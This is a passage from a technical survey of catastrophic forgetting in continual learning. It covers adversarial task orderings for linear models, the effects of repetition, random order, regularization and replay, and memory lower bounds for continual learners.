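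Forgetting can exceed ½ only if most of the solution lines are nearly perpendicular to the last one, so they must be crowded near the starting angle. Even with ten tasks, forgetting rises from 0.38 to 0.43 if four lines lie within a tiny fraction of a degree of 0° and the other six are at 15°, 30° and so on up to 90°.

The proof by Evron and colleagues does this with many more lines. To push forgetting above $1-\varepsilon$, they place $(72-12\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2+1$ lines evenly between 0 and the small angle $\sqrt{\varepsilon/6}$ (in radians), and another $12/\varepsilon$ lines evenly from there to 90°. Three things keep forgetting below 1:

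- The error vector shrinks a little while the learner works through the crowded lines.
- It shrinks somewhat more on the way to 90°, where the lines are farther apart.
- Some tasks lie outside the crowd, and the crowded lines are not quite perpendicular to the last one.

Each of these multiplies forgetting by at least $1-\varepsilon/3$, so the product of the three factors is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For forgetting of at least 0.9, the recipe uses 7,201 tasks. Of these, 7,081 lie within about 7.4 degrees of the start, and the other 120 cover the rest of the right angle.

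The recipe uses $72/\varepsilon^2+1$ tasks in total, so with $k$ tasks the shortfall $\varepsilon$ is about $8.5/\sqrt{k}$, which gives the $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the theorem. Sweeping the right angle with more lines preserves more of the error vector but also increases the share of tasks that the learner does not forget completely. The best trade-off uses a number of lines proportional to $\sqrt{k}$ for the sweep and puts the rest in the crowd.

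The constants in the proof are loose. The 7,201 tasks produce forgetting of about 0.97, and 500 tasks are enough for 0.9 if 450 lines lie within the first tenth of a degree and the other 50 are spaced evenly up to 90°. Getting within 1% of the upper limit with the original construction would take 720,001 tasks.

Evron and colleagues point out a parallel with the quantum Zeno effect in physics. Measuring a quantum system also projects its state, and a physicist can steer the state by making many measurements, each only slightly different from the last.

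### Linear classifiers

In *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023) extend the projection analysis to a linear classifier, which labels an input $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w^\top x$. They assume that the tasks are jointly separable rather than jointly realizable, meaning that some $w$ satisfies $y\,w^\top x \ge 1$ for every example of every task.

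Their learner minimizes the exponential loss $e^{-y w^\top x}$, summed over the current examples, plus a weak penalty on moving away from the previous weights. Without the penalty, the loss would have no minimum, since larger weights in a separating direction always lower it. They prove that for almost all separable datasets, as the penalty tends to zero, the direction of the weights approaches the direction found by a simpler procedure, which moves to the nearest point satisfying $y\,w^\top x \ge 1$ on all the current examples. This move is again a projection, but onto a region with flat sides instead of a line or plane. As before, the distance to the set of joint solutions never grows.

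A task's forgetting is the largest squared hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)^2$, on any of its examples. A value below 1 means the classifier still labels the whole task correctly. Forgetting is at most $R^2\|w^\star\|^2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input and $w^\star$ is the shortest weight vector that solves every task.

The adversarial collection has one example per task. The inputs are three-dimensional vectors of length 1, spread evenly on a plane slightly above the horizontal plane. The shortest joint solution has length 10, which caps forgetting at 100. When forgetting on a task is near 100, $y\,w^\top x$ is near −9, so the classifier assigns the wrong label with high confidence.

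The 2023 paper proves that the learner behaves like the projection procedure, that the distance never grows, and that forgetting cannot exceed the ceiling. The evidence that this collection reaches the ceiling is numerical. In the paper's plots, average and maximum forgetting do not decay as the number of tasks increases, and at some point in the sequence they "seemingly" become arbitrarily bad. A comparison table in the appendix gives the ceiling as the limit, but only for the most forgotten task, and the main text presents the construction as an example, not a theorem. The evidence for maximal average forgetting is therefore stronger for regression than for classification.

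### When the engineer picks the order greedily

The regression construction relies on small steps, so an engineer who controls the task order might counter it by always taking the largest step available. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein et al., 2025) studies two such rules. One picks the unseen task that would move the weights farthest, and the other picks the one with the highest current loss. Both tend to put dissimilar tasks next to each other.

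On the ten lines, either rule starts with the 90° task and reaches $w^\star$ in one step. More generally, Tsipory and colleagues prove that if every task leaves only one direction free, as in the plane, the largest-step rule ends with an average loss of at most $1/(eT)$ after one pass over $T$ tasks, where $e \approx 2.718$. This rules out the whole family of constructions based on such lines. (Their loss is divided by $R^2\|w^\star\|^2$, so its ceiling is 1, and after a single pass it equals forgetting.)

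In the paper's experiments on 50 random regression tasks, and on 50 two-way image classification tasks made from the CIFAR-100 dataset, both greedy rules also lowered the average error faster than a random order did. The highest-loss rule worked just as well with losses estimated from only 1% of the images, so it need not take much computation.

But an adversary who knows the rule and can design tasks that leave different numbers of directions free can still defeat it. For any number of weights $d \ge 30$, Tsipory and colleagues construct $d-1$ jointly realizable tasks on which both greedy rules, seeing each task once, end with a loss of at least

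$$\frac18-\frac1{4d}$$

They demonstrate this with 999 tasks and 1,000 weights. The greedy rule always selects the task that seems most useful, yet the average loss over all tasks slowly rises and the learner forgets almost everything it learns. Their lower bound on forgetting is only about an eighth of the ceiling, which proves that the forgetting is catastrophic in this report's terminology, but not that it is maximal, as they describe it.

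The theorem needs more weights as the number of tasks grows, but three weights are enough for a much weaker failure. For seven collection sizes between 39 and 39,999,999 tasks, there are collections on which both rules end with a loss above 0.0000278. This lower bound is tiny, but it does not shrink as the collection grows. At the largest size, it is about 3,000 times the $1/(eT)$ limit that holds when every task leaves one direction free.

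A random order avoids this weakness. Its expected loss after $k$ tasks is at most $13/\sqrt{k}$ on any jointly realizable collection, although this bound falls below $1/8$ only after about 10,800 tasks. Tsipory and colleagues also show that greedy selection avoids the weakness if the engineer can repeat tasks or switches to a random order once the steps become small.

### How far the result reaches

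A short task sequence causes limited forgetting, as the ten-task examples show, and even the most damaging arrangement in a plane needs hundreds of tasks to approach the upper limit. The last task matters more than the others because forgetting depends on it being unlike most of the earlier tasks. If the adversary had to cycle through the same tasks instead of presenting each task only once, forgetting would eventually vanish.

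Standard measures of task similarity might not show that a sequence will cause severe forgetting. For example, *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) gives upper bounds on forgetting that depend on the task order and on the distance between the best weights for each pair of tasks. By that distance, the ten tasks in the plane could count as identical, since $w^\star$ is optimal for all of them. Forgetting here depends on how the angles between their solution lines add up over the sequence.

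Storing one example would be enough to prevent forgetting in the ten-task sequence. A learner that kept the single example from the 0° task and fitted it together with the 10° task would solve all ten tasks at the second step, because any two different solution lines in the plane meet only at $w^\star$.

Regularization can protect the learner too, without storing any examples. In their 2023 paper, Evron and colleagues prove that a linear regression learner forgets nothing if it measures the distance from its previous weights using the matrix

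$$B_t = \sum_{i<t}\sum_{x\in S_i} xx^\top$$

where $S_i$ is the data of the $i$-th task. This is the full version of the Fisher information that elastic weight consolidation uses. It makes changes that would affect old predictions costly and leaves all other changes free. On the ten lines, this learner would slide along the 0° line until it met the 10° line at $w^\star$. The protection has a price, because the matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of weights. The common shortcut of keeping one importance value per weight discards most of it, and the guarantee does not cover that shortcut.

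The guarantee also fails for classification. In an example from Evron and colleagues, the first task has two perpendicular inputs in a plane. The matrix is then the same in every direction, so the penalty reduces to ordinary distance, which does not prevent forgetting. With many more weights than examples, the matrix often leaves some directions unpenalized, and the learner can use those to fit new tasks without forgetting old ones.

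How much of this applies to neural networks depends on how they are trained. If an engineer freezes a pretrained network and trains only a linear last layer with the squared loss, the model is exactly the one in the theorem, with the frozen network's outputs as its inputs. A full network is not linear in its weights, but a very wide one can be nearly linear. In this kernel regime, the weights move so little during training that the network's output stays close to its linear approximation around the starting point. The vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, computed at the start, then replaces the input $x$. Evron and colleagues note that any result on linear regression can be applied to networks in this regime, and the 2023 guarantee for Fisher weighting also extends to them.

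The projection picture carries over to the kernel regime, so the distance to a joint solution still never grows and the loss is still bounded. If $w^\star$ now stands for the change in weights that solves every task, the weights always stay within $2\|w^\star\|$ of where they started, so a long sequence alone does not push them out of the regime. The worst-case sequence is harder to carry over, because an adversary can choose any input vectors in the linear model but in a network would have to find actual images or texts whose derivative vectors turn through a right angle in hundreds of tiny steps. Whether ordinary data contain such a series is an empirical question.

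Most networks used in practice learn new internal features as they train, which takes them outside the kernel regime. Their derivative vectors then change from task to task, and their solution spaces are curved. Training on a new task is no longer a projection onto a fixed flat space, so it can move the network farther from a joint solution, and the upper bound on the loss is no longer guaranteed.

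## How repetition, random order and replay change the worst case

In the sequences that make a linear learner forget almost everything, no task repeats. In the earlier example of ten lines in the plane, the learner's error vector lies along the 90° line after the tenth task. If the sequence starts over, the next task has its solution line at 0°, perpendicular to the error, so the learner lands on $w^\star$. Forgetting drops from 0.38 to zero and stays there. A second pass would eliminate forgetting just as quickly for the sequence of 7,201 tasks that drives it to about 0.97.

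An adversary whose tasks must recur therefore needs a different collection of tasks. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that no collection keeps forgetting high forever under repetition. The assumptions are the same as before, so forgetting is a loss of at most 1.

### Two tasks that alternate

Suppose two tasks in a plane have solution lines that meet at $w^\star$ at an angle $\theta$, and the learner alternates between them. It starts with an error vector of length 1 along the first line. Each further task turns the error onto the other line and multiplies its length by $\cos\theta$. With $c = \cos^2\theta$, the squared length after $k$ steps is $c^{k-1}$. If $k$ is even, the learner has just fitted the second task, and its squared distance from the first line is a fraction $1-c$ of that squared length. The average over the two tasks is

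$$\tfrac12\,c^{\,k-1}(1-c)$$

Tasks with more inputs can have several principal angles, and the angle with the largest value of this expression then sets the worst case.

The adversary chooses the angle, and forgetting is greatest when $c = (k-1)/k$. This gives an angle of 45 degrees and forgetting of 0.125 after one cycle ($k=2$), and about 18 degrees and 0.019 after five cycles. For large $k$, the worst-case forgetting is roughly $0.18/k$.

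| Angle | Forgetting after 1 cycle | After 5 cycles | After 50 cycles | Squared distance to $w^\star$ after 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0005 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 18.4° | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.0000015 | 0.00003 |
| 5.7° | 0.0050 | 0.0046 | 0.0018 | 0.37 |
| 1° | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.97 |

The adversary can make the distance to $w^\star$ shrink arbitrarily slowly by choosing a tiny angle between the two tasks. But tasks at a tiny angle are nearly the same, so a learner that fits one has almost no loss on the other. At one degree, the learner has covered hardly any of the distance to $w^\star$ after 50 cycles, yet it never forgets much. Forgetting therefore has an upper bound that holds for all angles, while the distance has no such bound.

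Moderately similar tasks cause the most forgetting after one pass through the sequence. With many passes, the worst case shifts to nearly identical tasks, because by then the learner has solved all the less similar ones.

### Longer cycles

Now let $T$ tasks repeat in a fixed cycle. After $n$ cycles the learner has taken $k = nT$ steps. Let $d$ be the number of weights and $r$ the largest number of independent inputs that any task may have. For at least three tasks and more than $T$ cycles, so that $k > T^2$, Evron and colleagues prove that

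$$\frac{T^2}{24\,e\,k}\;\le\;\sup_{S} F_{\tau,S}(k)\;\le\;\min\left\{\frac{T^2}{\sqrt{k}},\;\frac{T^2(d-r)}{2k}\right\}$$

For a fixed number of tasks, the right-hand side tends to zero, so cyclic orderings are not catastrophic, even when the adversary chooses the tasks and their order within the cycle.

The proof bounds the current loss on each task using the learner's progress toward $w^\star$ over the next cycle. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the squared distance to $w^\star$ will fall during that cycle. By Pythagoras, $\Delta$ is the sum of the squared lengths of the cycle's steps. The learner reaches the solution space of task $m$ after $m$ steps, so its current distance from that space is at most the sum of those $m$ step lengths. The square of that sum is at most $m$ times the sum of the squares, so the current loss on task $m$ is at most $m\Delta$. The loss on the last task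 is zero, so averaging over all $T$ tasks gives forgetting of at most $(T-1)\Delta/2$.

The squared distance starts at 1 or less, so the drops over all cycles total at most 1, and their average over $n$ cycles is at most $1/n$. Bounding the drop in one particular cycle is harder, because a large drop could follow several small ones. Evron and colleagues show that $\Delta$ is at most $2\sqrt{T/n}$ for any number of weights, and also at most $(d-r)/n$. Substituting $n = k/T$ gives the two upper bounds.

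If the cycle runs back and forth through the tasks, worst-case forgetting is $T^2/k$ up to a constant factor. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the solution lines are a small angle $\delta$ apart (in radians), so that the farthest line is about $T\delta/2$ away from the nearest. After $k$ steps the squared error is about $e^{-k\delta^2}$, and forgetting is about $\tfrac{1}{12}T^2\delta^2e^{-k\delta^2}$. A larger $\delta$ makes each mistake more serious but also speeds up learning. The adversary does best with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{k}$, which gives about $T^2/(12ek)$.

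These guarantees can take a long time to become useful. Evron and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector that trains in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at night, which makes $T = 4$. For a large model, only the bound $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ helps, and it falls below 0.1 after 25,600 training sessions, which take about 17 and a half years at four a day.

Swartworth, Kong and colleagues improved this upper bound in *Nearly optimal bounds for cyclic forgetting* (2023). Evron and colleagues (2025) list the improved bound as $T^3/k$ up to a constant factor, still independent of the number of weights. If that constant were 1, the detector would need 160 days. The upper bound is still a factor of $T$ above the lower bound. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* cites Yu and Diakonikolas (2026) for tight bounds on the cyclic Kaczmarz method.

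Repetition also reduces forgetting in the linear classifier, at a rate that depends on the ceiling $C = \|w^\star\|^2R^2$, where $R$ is the length of the longest input. Evron and colleagues proved in 2023 that after $k$ steps on $T$ tasks, forgetting as a share of this ceiling is at most about $e^{-k/(16T^2C)}$ in a cycle and $e^{-k/(4TC)}$ in random order. The adversarial classification tasks in the previous section had $C = 100$. With 20 such tasks, the exponent reaches −1 after 640,000 steps in a cycle and 8,000 in random order.

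### Random order

As explained earlier, the linear learner's average regret, which is its average loss on each task just before it arrives, is at most $1/k$ on every sequence. When each task is drawn uniformly at random from the whole collection, each task already seen is as likely to come next as any other. The expected loss over the whole collection, averaged over the $k$ steps, is therefore also at most $1/k$.

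This argument covers the average over all steps, but the learner keeps only its last weights, and its expected loss could in principle rise near the end. Evron and colleagues dealt with the last step in 2022. If every draw is uniform and independent, so that tasks may repeat, expected forgetting satisfies

$$\sup_S\;\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[F_{\tau,S}(k)\right]\;\le\;\frac{9\,(d-\bar r)}{k}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average number of independent inputs per task. The bound holds for every allowed task collection and does not depend on the number of tasks.

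The 7,201 tasks in the plane have $d=2$ and $\bar r=1$. If the engineer makes 7,201 random draws from them instead of following the adversary's order, expected forgetting is at most $9/7201$, or 0.00125. The true value is far lower because about 120 of the draws land outside the cluster of lines near 0°, and each time the sequence leaves the cluster and returns, the squared error shrinks on average to little more than a third of its previous value.

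The guarantee applies to the average over all possible draws. The adversary's order is one of those draws, and although it is extremely unlikely, it causes just as much forgetting if it comes up. The expectation alone implies that forgetting reaches 0.97 in at most 0.13% of the draws.

The guarantee also requires that the adversary neither control the draw nor see its outcome before designing the tasks. If an engineer shuffles the delivery dates for 7,201 batches of data but the supplier decides what goes into each batch when its date comes up, the supplier can still deliver the 0° line first and the 90° line last, which brings forgetting back to 0.97. An engineer who can choose at random which region a car visits next meets the requirement without storing any data, provided that nobody changes the regions in response.

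Random order works even if no task ever repeats. In their 2025 paper, Evron and colleagues prove that if the learner sees each task at most once, in random order, its expected forgetting after $k$ tasks is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{7}{\sqrt[4]{k-1}},\;\frac{d-\bar r+1}{k-1}\right)\|w^\star\|^2R^2$$

where $R$ now bounds the data matrices. That paper halves the squared error, so one has to double its numbers to compare them with the earlier ones. For a shuffled single pass through the 7,201 tasks, the doubled bound is about 0.00056. Randomness alone therefore prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long sequence. Greedy orders do need repetition, and Tsipory and colleagues prove that with it the largest-step rule brings the loss down at the rate $1/\sqrt[3]{k}$.

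Random order can also cause much less forgetting than a cycle. With 128 tasks in a plane, the worst collection for a cycle causes forgetting of at least $251/k$ after more than 128 cycles, while random draws from the same collection cause at most $9/k$ in expectation. Evron and colleagues tested such a collection in 2022 with five random seeds and found less forgetting under random order.

Many popular benchmarks draw their tasks at random, which is the favorable case in these theorems. Evron and colleagues (2025) warn that this may contaminate the benchmarks, since forgetting could fade because of the random order rather than the method being tested. They suggest that gradually changing data might be a harder and more relevant test. Their theorems concern linear models, but they point to experiments by Lesort and colleagues in which forgetting also decreased under ordinary training as training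 continued on more randomly composed tasks.

### Guarantees for models of any size

The bound $9(d-\bar r)/k$ is not very informative for large models. If each task leaves a million directions free, the bound falls below 1 only after nine million tasks. In 2025, Evron and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of free directions by showing that learning a whole task is equivalent to a single gradient step on a different loss. This loss is half the squared distance from the weights to the task's solution space. Its gradient is the vector from the nearest solution to the weights, so a gradient descent step with step size 1 lands exactly on that solution.

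Continual learning in random order is thus a case of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which computes each step from a random piece of the data. The steps here are larger than most earlier theory of SGD allowed. Using a new analysis for such steps, Evron and colleagues proved that the expected loss over all tasks is at most $2\|w^\star\|^2R^2/\sqrt[4]{k}$, regardless of the number of weights or tasks.

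Later work improved the rate quickly. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025) gave the bound of $13/\sqrt{k}$ in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, and Tsipory and colleagues used it as the benchmark for their greedy rules. Dereziński and Dong then improved the rate to $k^{-3/4}$, according to *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence*. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (2026) reached $1/k$ for the randomized Kaczmarz method and for SGD on regression without noise. On a suitable scale, $3/\epsilon$ steps are enough to bring the expected error down to $\epsilon$.

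*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence* derives the same $1/k$ rate for forgetting in continual linear regression. It also gives a bound for smooth convex losses in general, a class that includes projections onto the flat-sided regions of the linear classifier. This bound has a constant of 1,056 and the cube of a logarithm, so for a classifier it improves on the trivial bound only after more than ten million tasks.

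In the worst case, no learner can get its average loss over all $k$ tasks below order $1/k$ after $k$ random draws. An adversary could hide one unusual task among $k-1$ copies of a trivial one. The draws miss the unusual task about 37% of the time, and a learner that never saw it cannot know its label, so the average loss is of order $1/k$. This limit applies even to a learner with perfect memory, because it comes from unseen tasks.

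### Penalties that grow with time

Regularization reached the $1/k$ rate about a year before plain training did. In *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, the learner minimizes at step $t$

$$\tfrac12\|Xw-y\|^2+\tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2$$

where $X$ and $y$ are the data of the current task. The penalty keeps the learner from fitting the task completely. If the task has one input of length $R$, the weights move only a fraction $R^2/(R^2+\lambda_t)$ of the way to the nearest solution.

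With a fixed penalty of $\lambda = R^2(\ln k - 1)$, this fraction is $1/\ln k$, and the expected loss over all tasks after $k$ random draws is at most $5\|w^\star\|^2R^2\ln k/k$ for a learner that starts at zero. To remove the logarithm, the penalty must increase over time:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{13R^2}{3}\cdot\frac{k+1}{k-t+2}\qquad\text{gives}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}\right]\le\frac{20\,\|w^\star\|^2R^2}{k+1}$$

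Cutting training short has the same effect. The learner may drop the penalty if the number of gradient steps per task decreases linearly over the sequence.

The table below compares the guarantees after 10,000 random draws, with $\|w^\star\| = R = 1$ and all values scaled so that the ceiling is 1.

| Source | Learner | Upper bound at $k = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | no penalty | $0.0009\,(d-\bar r)$ |
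| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | no penalty | 0.40 |
| Attia and colleagues | no penalty | 0.13 |
| *Optimal Rates* | fixed penalty | 0.0092 |
| *Optimal Rates* | increasing penalty | 0.0040 |

Both penalties depend on $k$, so the engineer must know the length of the sequence in advance. The increasing penalty also reduces plasticity. In a sequence of 1,000 tasks with one input of length $R$ each, the first task moves the weights 19% of the way to a solution and the last only 0.05%. In random order this does little harm on average, since the last task is no more unusual than any other. But an adversary could put an unusual task last, when the learner can hardly learn it.

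*Optimal Rates* left open whether the penalty was essential or just made the proof easier. The 2026 results show that it isn't essential in random order, since training without a penalty achieves the same rate. In a cycle, however, a penalty provably improves the worst case when the number of tasks is large. Cai and Diakonikolas proved an upper bound of about $T\sqrt{\ln(k/T)}/k$ for a fixed penalty that grows with the number of tasks, while the worst case without a penalty is at least $T^2/(24ek)$.

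Increasing the penalty over time can also endanger convergence to a joint solution, as Evron and colleagues showed in their 2023 paper on classification. In their harmful schedule, the penalty increases at a doubly exponential rate but always stays close to zero. The schedule in *Optimal Rates* uses large penalties that increase far more slowly, and it applies to regression, so the two results don't conflict.

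For any schedule of this simple penalty, some collection of tasks makes the loss on seen tasks at least of order $1/k$ with probability at least 1/10, so no schedule beats that rate in the worst case. This limit, unlike the one from unseen tasks, applies only to penalties that weight all directions equally. The full Fisher-weighted penalty of the previous section avoids it and prevents all forgetting, but it needs much more memory.

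### When replay helps and when it hurts

Replay lets the learner revisit single examples instead of whole tasks. In the linear model, the learner then moves to the nearest weights that fit both the new task and the stored examples. If the stored examples span all the inputs of the old tasks, forgetting is zero. Even with a smaller store, each step ends at least as close to $w^\star$ as the same step would without replay, because $w^\star$ fits every stored example.

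Being closer to $w^\star$ does not guarantee a lower loss, however, and replay can make forgetting much worse. Take three weights and $w^\star = (1,0,0)$. The first task has the inputs $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, both with label 0, which the initial weights of zero already fit. The second task has the single input $(0.1,\,0.1,\,0.99)$ with label 0.1. The outcome depends on what the learner has stored from the first task:

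| Stored inputs | Weights after the second task | Loss on the first task |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0.01, 0.01, 0.10) | 0.0099 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0.01, 0, 0.10) | 0.0100 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| both | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |

Without replay, the learner fits the new label almost entirely by changing its third weight a little. Storing $(0,0,1)$ prevents that change, so the learner must instead raise the first two weights a lot, and the change in the second weight greatly increases its error on the example it did not store. Its squared distance to $w^\star$ falls from 0.99 to 0.5, but its loss on the old task is 25 times higher than without replay. Storing the other example instead barely changes the loss, and the learner must store both to eliminate it. More replay is therefore not always better, even when the labels are clean and one model can solve all the tasks perfectly.

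*Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) distinguishes between learners that reset their weights to zero and fit the new task together with the stored examples, and learners that continue with their previous weights. The choice makes no difference here, because the weights are still zero after the first task.

For language models, the effect of replay also depends on where the old material enters training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a model that mixes an old behavior, with weight $\beta$, and a new one. Fine-tuning minimizes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the training data and the model's output distribution. If the data contain only the new behavior, the unique optimum is $\beta = 0$, so the old behavior disappears completely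 even though the model could still represent it. Mixing the old behavior into the model's output distribution, but not into the training data, does not change this optimum. Replay prevents the collapse only if old samples enter the training data. If they make up a tenth of the data and the model can match both behaviors exactly, the optimum is $\beta = 0.1$.

Replay can work without stored samples. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a transformer with two million parameters learned addition, reversal, sorting and modular addition on three-digit numbers, one after another. Penalizing changes in its predictions on examples it had generated itself eliminated forgetting. In a second experiment, on ordinary language modeling, penalizing the KL divergence between old and new predictions led to the least forgetting, with either real or self-generated text. The four tasks in the first experiment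 were not designed to interfere with one another, so it does not show how well replay would work if an adversary chose the tasks or tampered with the replayed examples.

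## Why limited memory forces forgetting on some sequence

Each destructive sequence described so far works against a particular way of training. Plain gradient descent fails on the ten lines in the plane, but a learner that stores a single example from the first task solves them all. A sequence on which every learner fails has to exploit something all learners share, and the obvious candidate is limited memory. In this section, forgetting means a drop in accuracy, measured as the share of wrong answers on old tasks that the learner had mastered when they arrived.

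### Counting what fits in memory

The simplest argument rests on three premises. The first is that the learner carries a finite state from task to task. This state is everything the learner keeps between tasks, including the weights, any importance values, stored examples, and records of which part of the network belongs to which task. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (Li, 2025) uses the same rule and counts any architecture choice that depends on past data as stored information. A network with about 1,560 parameters of 32 bits each has a state of 50,000 bits.

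The next premise is that tasks can be independent, so knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. Suppose each task consists of 100 new points, each labeled 0 or 1 by a coin flip. The labels for a thousand such tasks contain 100,000 bits of information. The tasks do not contradict one another, since a large enough lookup table solves them all.

Finally, once the last task is over, the learner must answer from its state alone. It therefore gives the same answers after any two histories that leave it in the same state.

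A state of 50,000 bits has $2^{50{,}000}$ possible values, and each value fixes one set of answers for the 100,000 points. For any set of answers, at most $2^{46{,}900}$ labelings differ from it on 10% of the points or fewer. So at most $2^{96{,}900}$ of the $2^{100{,}000}$ possible labelings are within 10% of the answers from some state. The learner therefore gets more than 10% of the answers wrong on all but at most one in $2^{3{,}100}$ labelings. If the learner makes random choices, the same count applies to every outcome of those choices.

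Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove a sharper version for ordinary bits on the way to a result about quantum ones. To recall each of $m$ random bits with probability $p$, a store needs $n$ bits, where

$$n \ge \left(1-H(p)\right)m, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how much uncertainty remains about a bit when a guess is right with probability $p$. It is 1 bit for a random guess ($p=1/2$) and 0 for a guess that is always right ($p=1$). If the learner's guesses leave at most $H(p)$ bits of uncertainty about each label, its state must hold at least $1-H(p)$ bits of information per label, and it can hold at most $n$ bits in total. The same proof covers average accuracy because $H$ is concave.

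If a learner has 50,000 bits of memory for 100,000 labels, $H(p)$ must be at least 0.5, so its average error is at least 11%. This average is over random labelings, so every learner with this much memory has an error of at least 11% on some sequence.

| Bits kept, out of 100,000 | Lowest possible average error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 32% |
| 25,000 | 21% |
| 50,000 | 11% |
| 75,000 | 4% |
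| 100,000 | 0% |

These errors are lower than a learner would make by storing some labels exactly and guessing the rest. If it stored half of the labels, it would get 25% wrong. Storing the majority label of each group of three points would give the same error rate with only 33,333 bits, since each label agrees with its majority three times out of four. Ambainis and colleagues show that better codes come very close to the limit, although their encoder sees all the bits at once, unlike a continual learner.

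With no memory at all, the average error is 50%, because guessing gets half of the labels right. This is the ceiling on the error that limited memory can force. If the state stays at 50,000 bits, the lowest possible error rises to 37% at 10,000 tasks and 46% at 100,000. On random labels, every learner with fixed memory therefore approaches this ceiling as the number of tasks grows. In *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, Javidnia (2026) includes the inability of a fixed memory to encode an unlimited number of independent facts among the obstructions that no method can remove.

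All of this error counts as forgetting only if the learner must master every task as it arrives. Otherwise it could store the first 500 tasks exactly and then stop learning, without forgetting any of them.

The counting argument is limited as an account of continual learning because it does not depend on the order of the tasks. A 50,000-bit model trained on all the tasks at once would make as many mistakes. To show that learning in sequence requires extra memory, one needs tasks that a small model can solve when it trains on all of them at once.

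### When one short answer solves every task

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022) construct such tasks in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*. Each of the $k$ tasks is a distribution over labeled inputs that are each $b$ bits long. The labels come from a hypothesis class, a fixed collection of functions that assign 0 or 1 to every input. The class has a VC dimension of order $d$, meaning that its functions can label at most about $d$ inputs in every possible way. One function in the class solves every task, so the tasks are jointly realizable, and writing that function down takes on the order of $db$ bits.

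The learner may draw as many examples as it likes from the current task, and nothing limits its computation. Only the memory that it carries from one task to the next is limited. At the end, it must produce a function from that memory, and with 99% probability the function's error must be at most $\epsilon$ on every task. The function need not belong to the class. Chen and colleagues prove that for some hypothesis classes, every such learner needs at least on the order of

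$$\frac{k\,d\,b}{\epsilon}$$

bits of memory. Doubling the number of tasks doubles the requirement, and so does halving the permitted error, even though the final answer could be short. Up to logarithmic factors, a learner can meet the requirement by keeping a separate training set for every task. In the worst case, no cleverer method does much better than that.

A simplified version of their construction shows what the extra memory is used for. It has 100 blocks, each with 10 rows of 1,000 points. Each block has a task containing one point from each of its rows, all labeled 1. A final task contains half of the points in each row of one block, all labeled 0 and none shown before. One function in the class solves all 101 tasks. It outputs 0 in the final task's block, except at the ten points shown from it earlier, and 1 everywhere else. Describing this function takes 107 bits, 7 for the block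 and 10 for each of the ten points.

During the first 100 tasks, however, answering 1 everywhere is correct, and nothing indicates which block will matter, so the learner must keep some information about all 1,000 rows. Otherwise, it can't recognize the ten old points when the final task arrives and must memorize which points that task labels 0, which takes a number of bits proportional to the 1,000 points in a row. In both cases, the memory required grows with the number of blocks, while the solution hardly grows.

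Chen and colleagues turn this into a proof by dividing the learner's work among three people. Alice holds the first $k$ tasks and sends one message to Bob, who holds the last task and sends one message to Charlie, who must label a single test point. The two messages are the learner's memory before and after the last task. The argument needs Charlie because without him, Alice could send Bob a short function that fits her tasks, and Bob could correct it using his own data without having to compress the result.

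The simplified version does not give the factor $b$, because longer rows do not make the old points much harder to recognize. The learner could split each row into 100 groups and store only which group contains the old point, which takes 7 bits however long the row is. The full proof uses a line of points in a grid instead of a single point in a row. No such short summary works for a line, and the learner has to store on the order of $b$ bits for each one.

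Making several passes over the same tasks reduces the memory needed. With $c$ passes, an algorithm by Chen and colleagues needs about $(k/\epsilon)^{2/c}\,db$ bits, apart from factors that are polynomial in $c$ and logarithmic in $k/\epsilon$. Ignoring those factors, for 1,000 tasks and a permitted error of 1%, the multiplier of $db$ falls from 100,000 in the one-pass lower bound to about 316 with four passes, 10 with ten, and less than 2 with 47.

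The algorithm is a form of boosting. On each pass, it trains a small classifier on a mixture of all the tasks, giving more weight to examples that the earlier classifiers got wrong. It doesn't store these weights, because it can recompute them from the saved classifiers when it sees an example again. The final answer is a majority vote of the classifiers, which usually lies outside the hypothesis class. Chen and colleagues prove that, for some classes, a learner whose answer must belong to the class still needs about $kdb/(\epsilon c^3)$ bits of memory with $c$ passes, so it needs far more passes to save as much memory.

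### Storing every answer that could still be right

In the example with the blocks, a learner that keeps just one good solution can fail, because answering 1 everywhere fits the first 100 tasks but not the last. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) generalize this point in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*. They call a continual learner optimal if, after every task, its parameters meet a chosen standard on all the tasks so far, such as an average error below some threshold.

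Parameter settings are interchangeable if no possible task separates them. Knoblauch and colleagues define perfect memory as the ability to reconstruct at least one member of every interchangeable group that still meets the standard on all past tasks. They prove that an optimal learner needs perfect memory if future tasks can single out any group. Intuitively, if the learner discards a group that was still viable, an opponent who sees this can present tasks that only that group solves.

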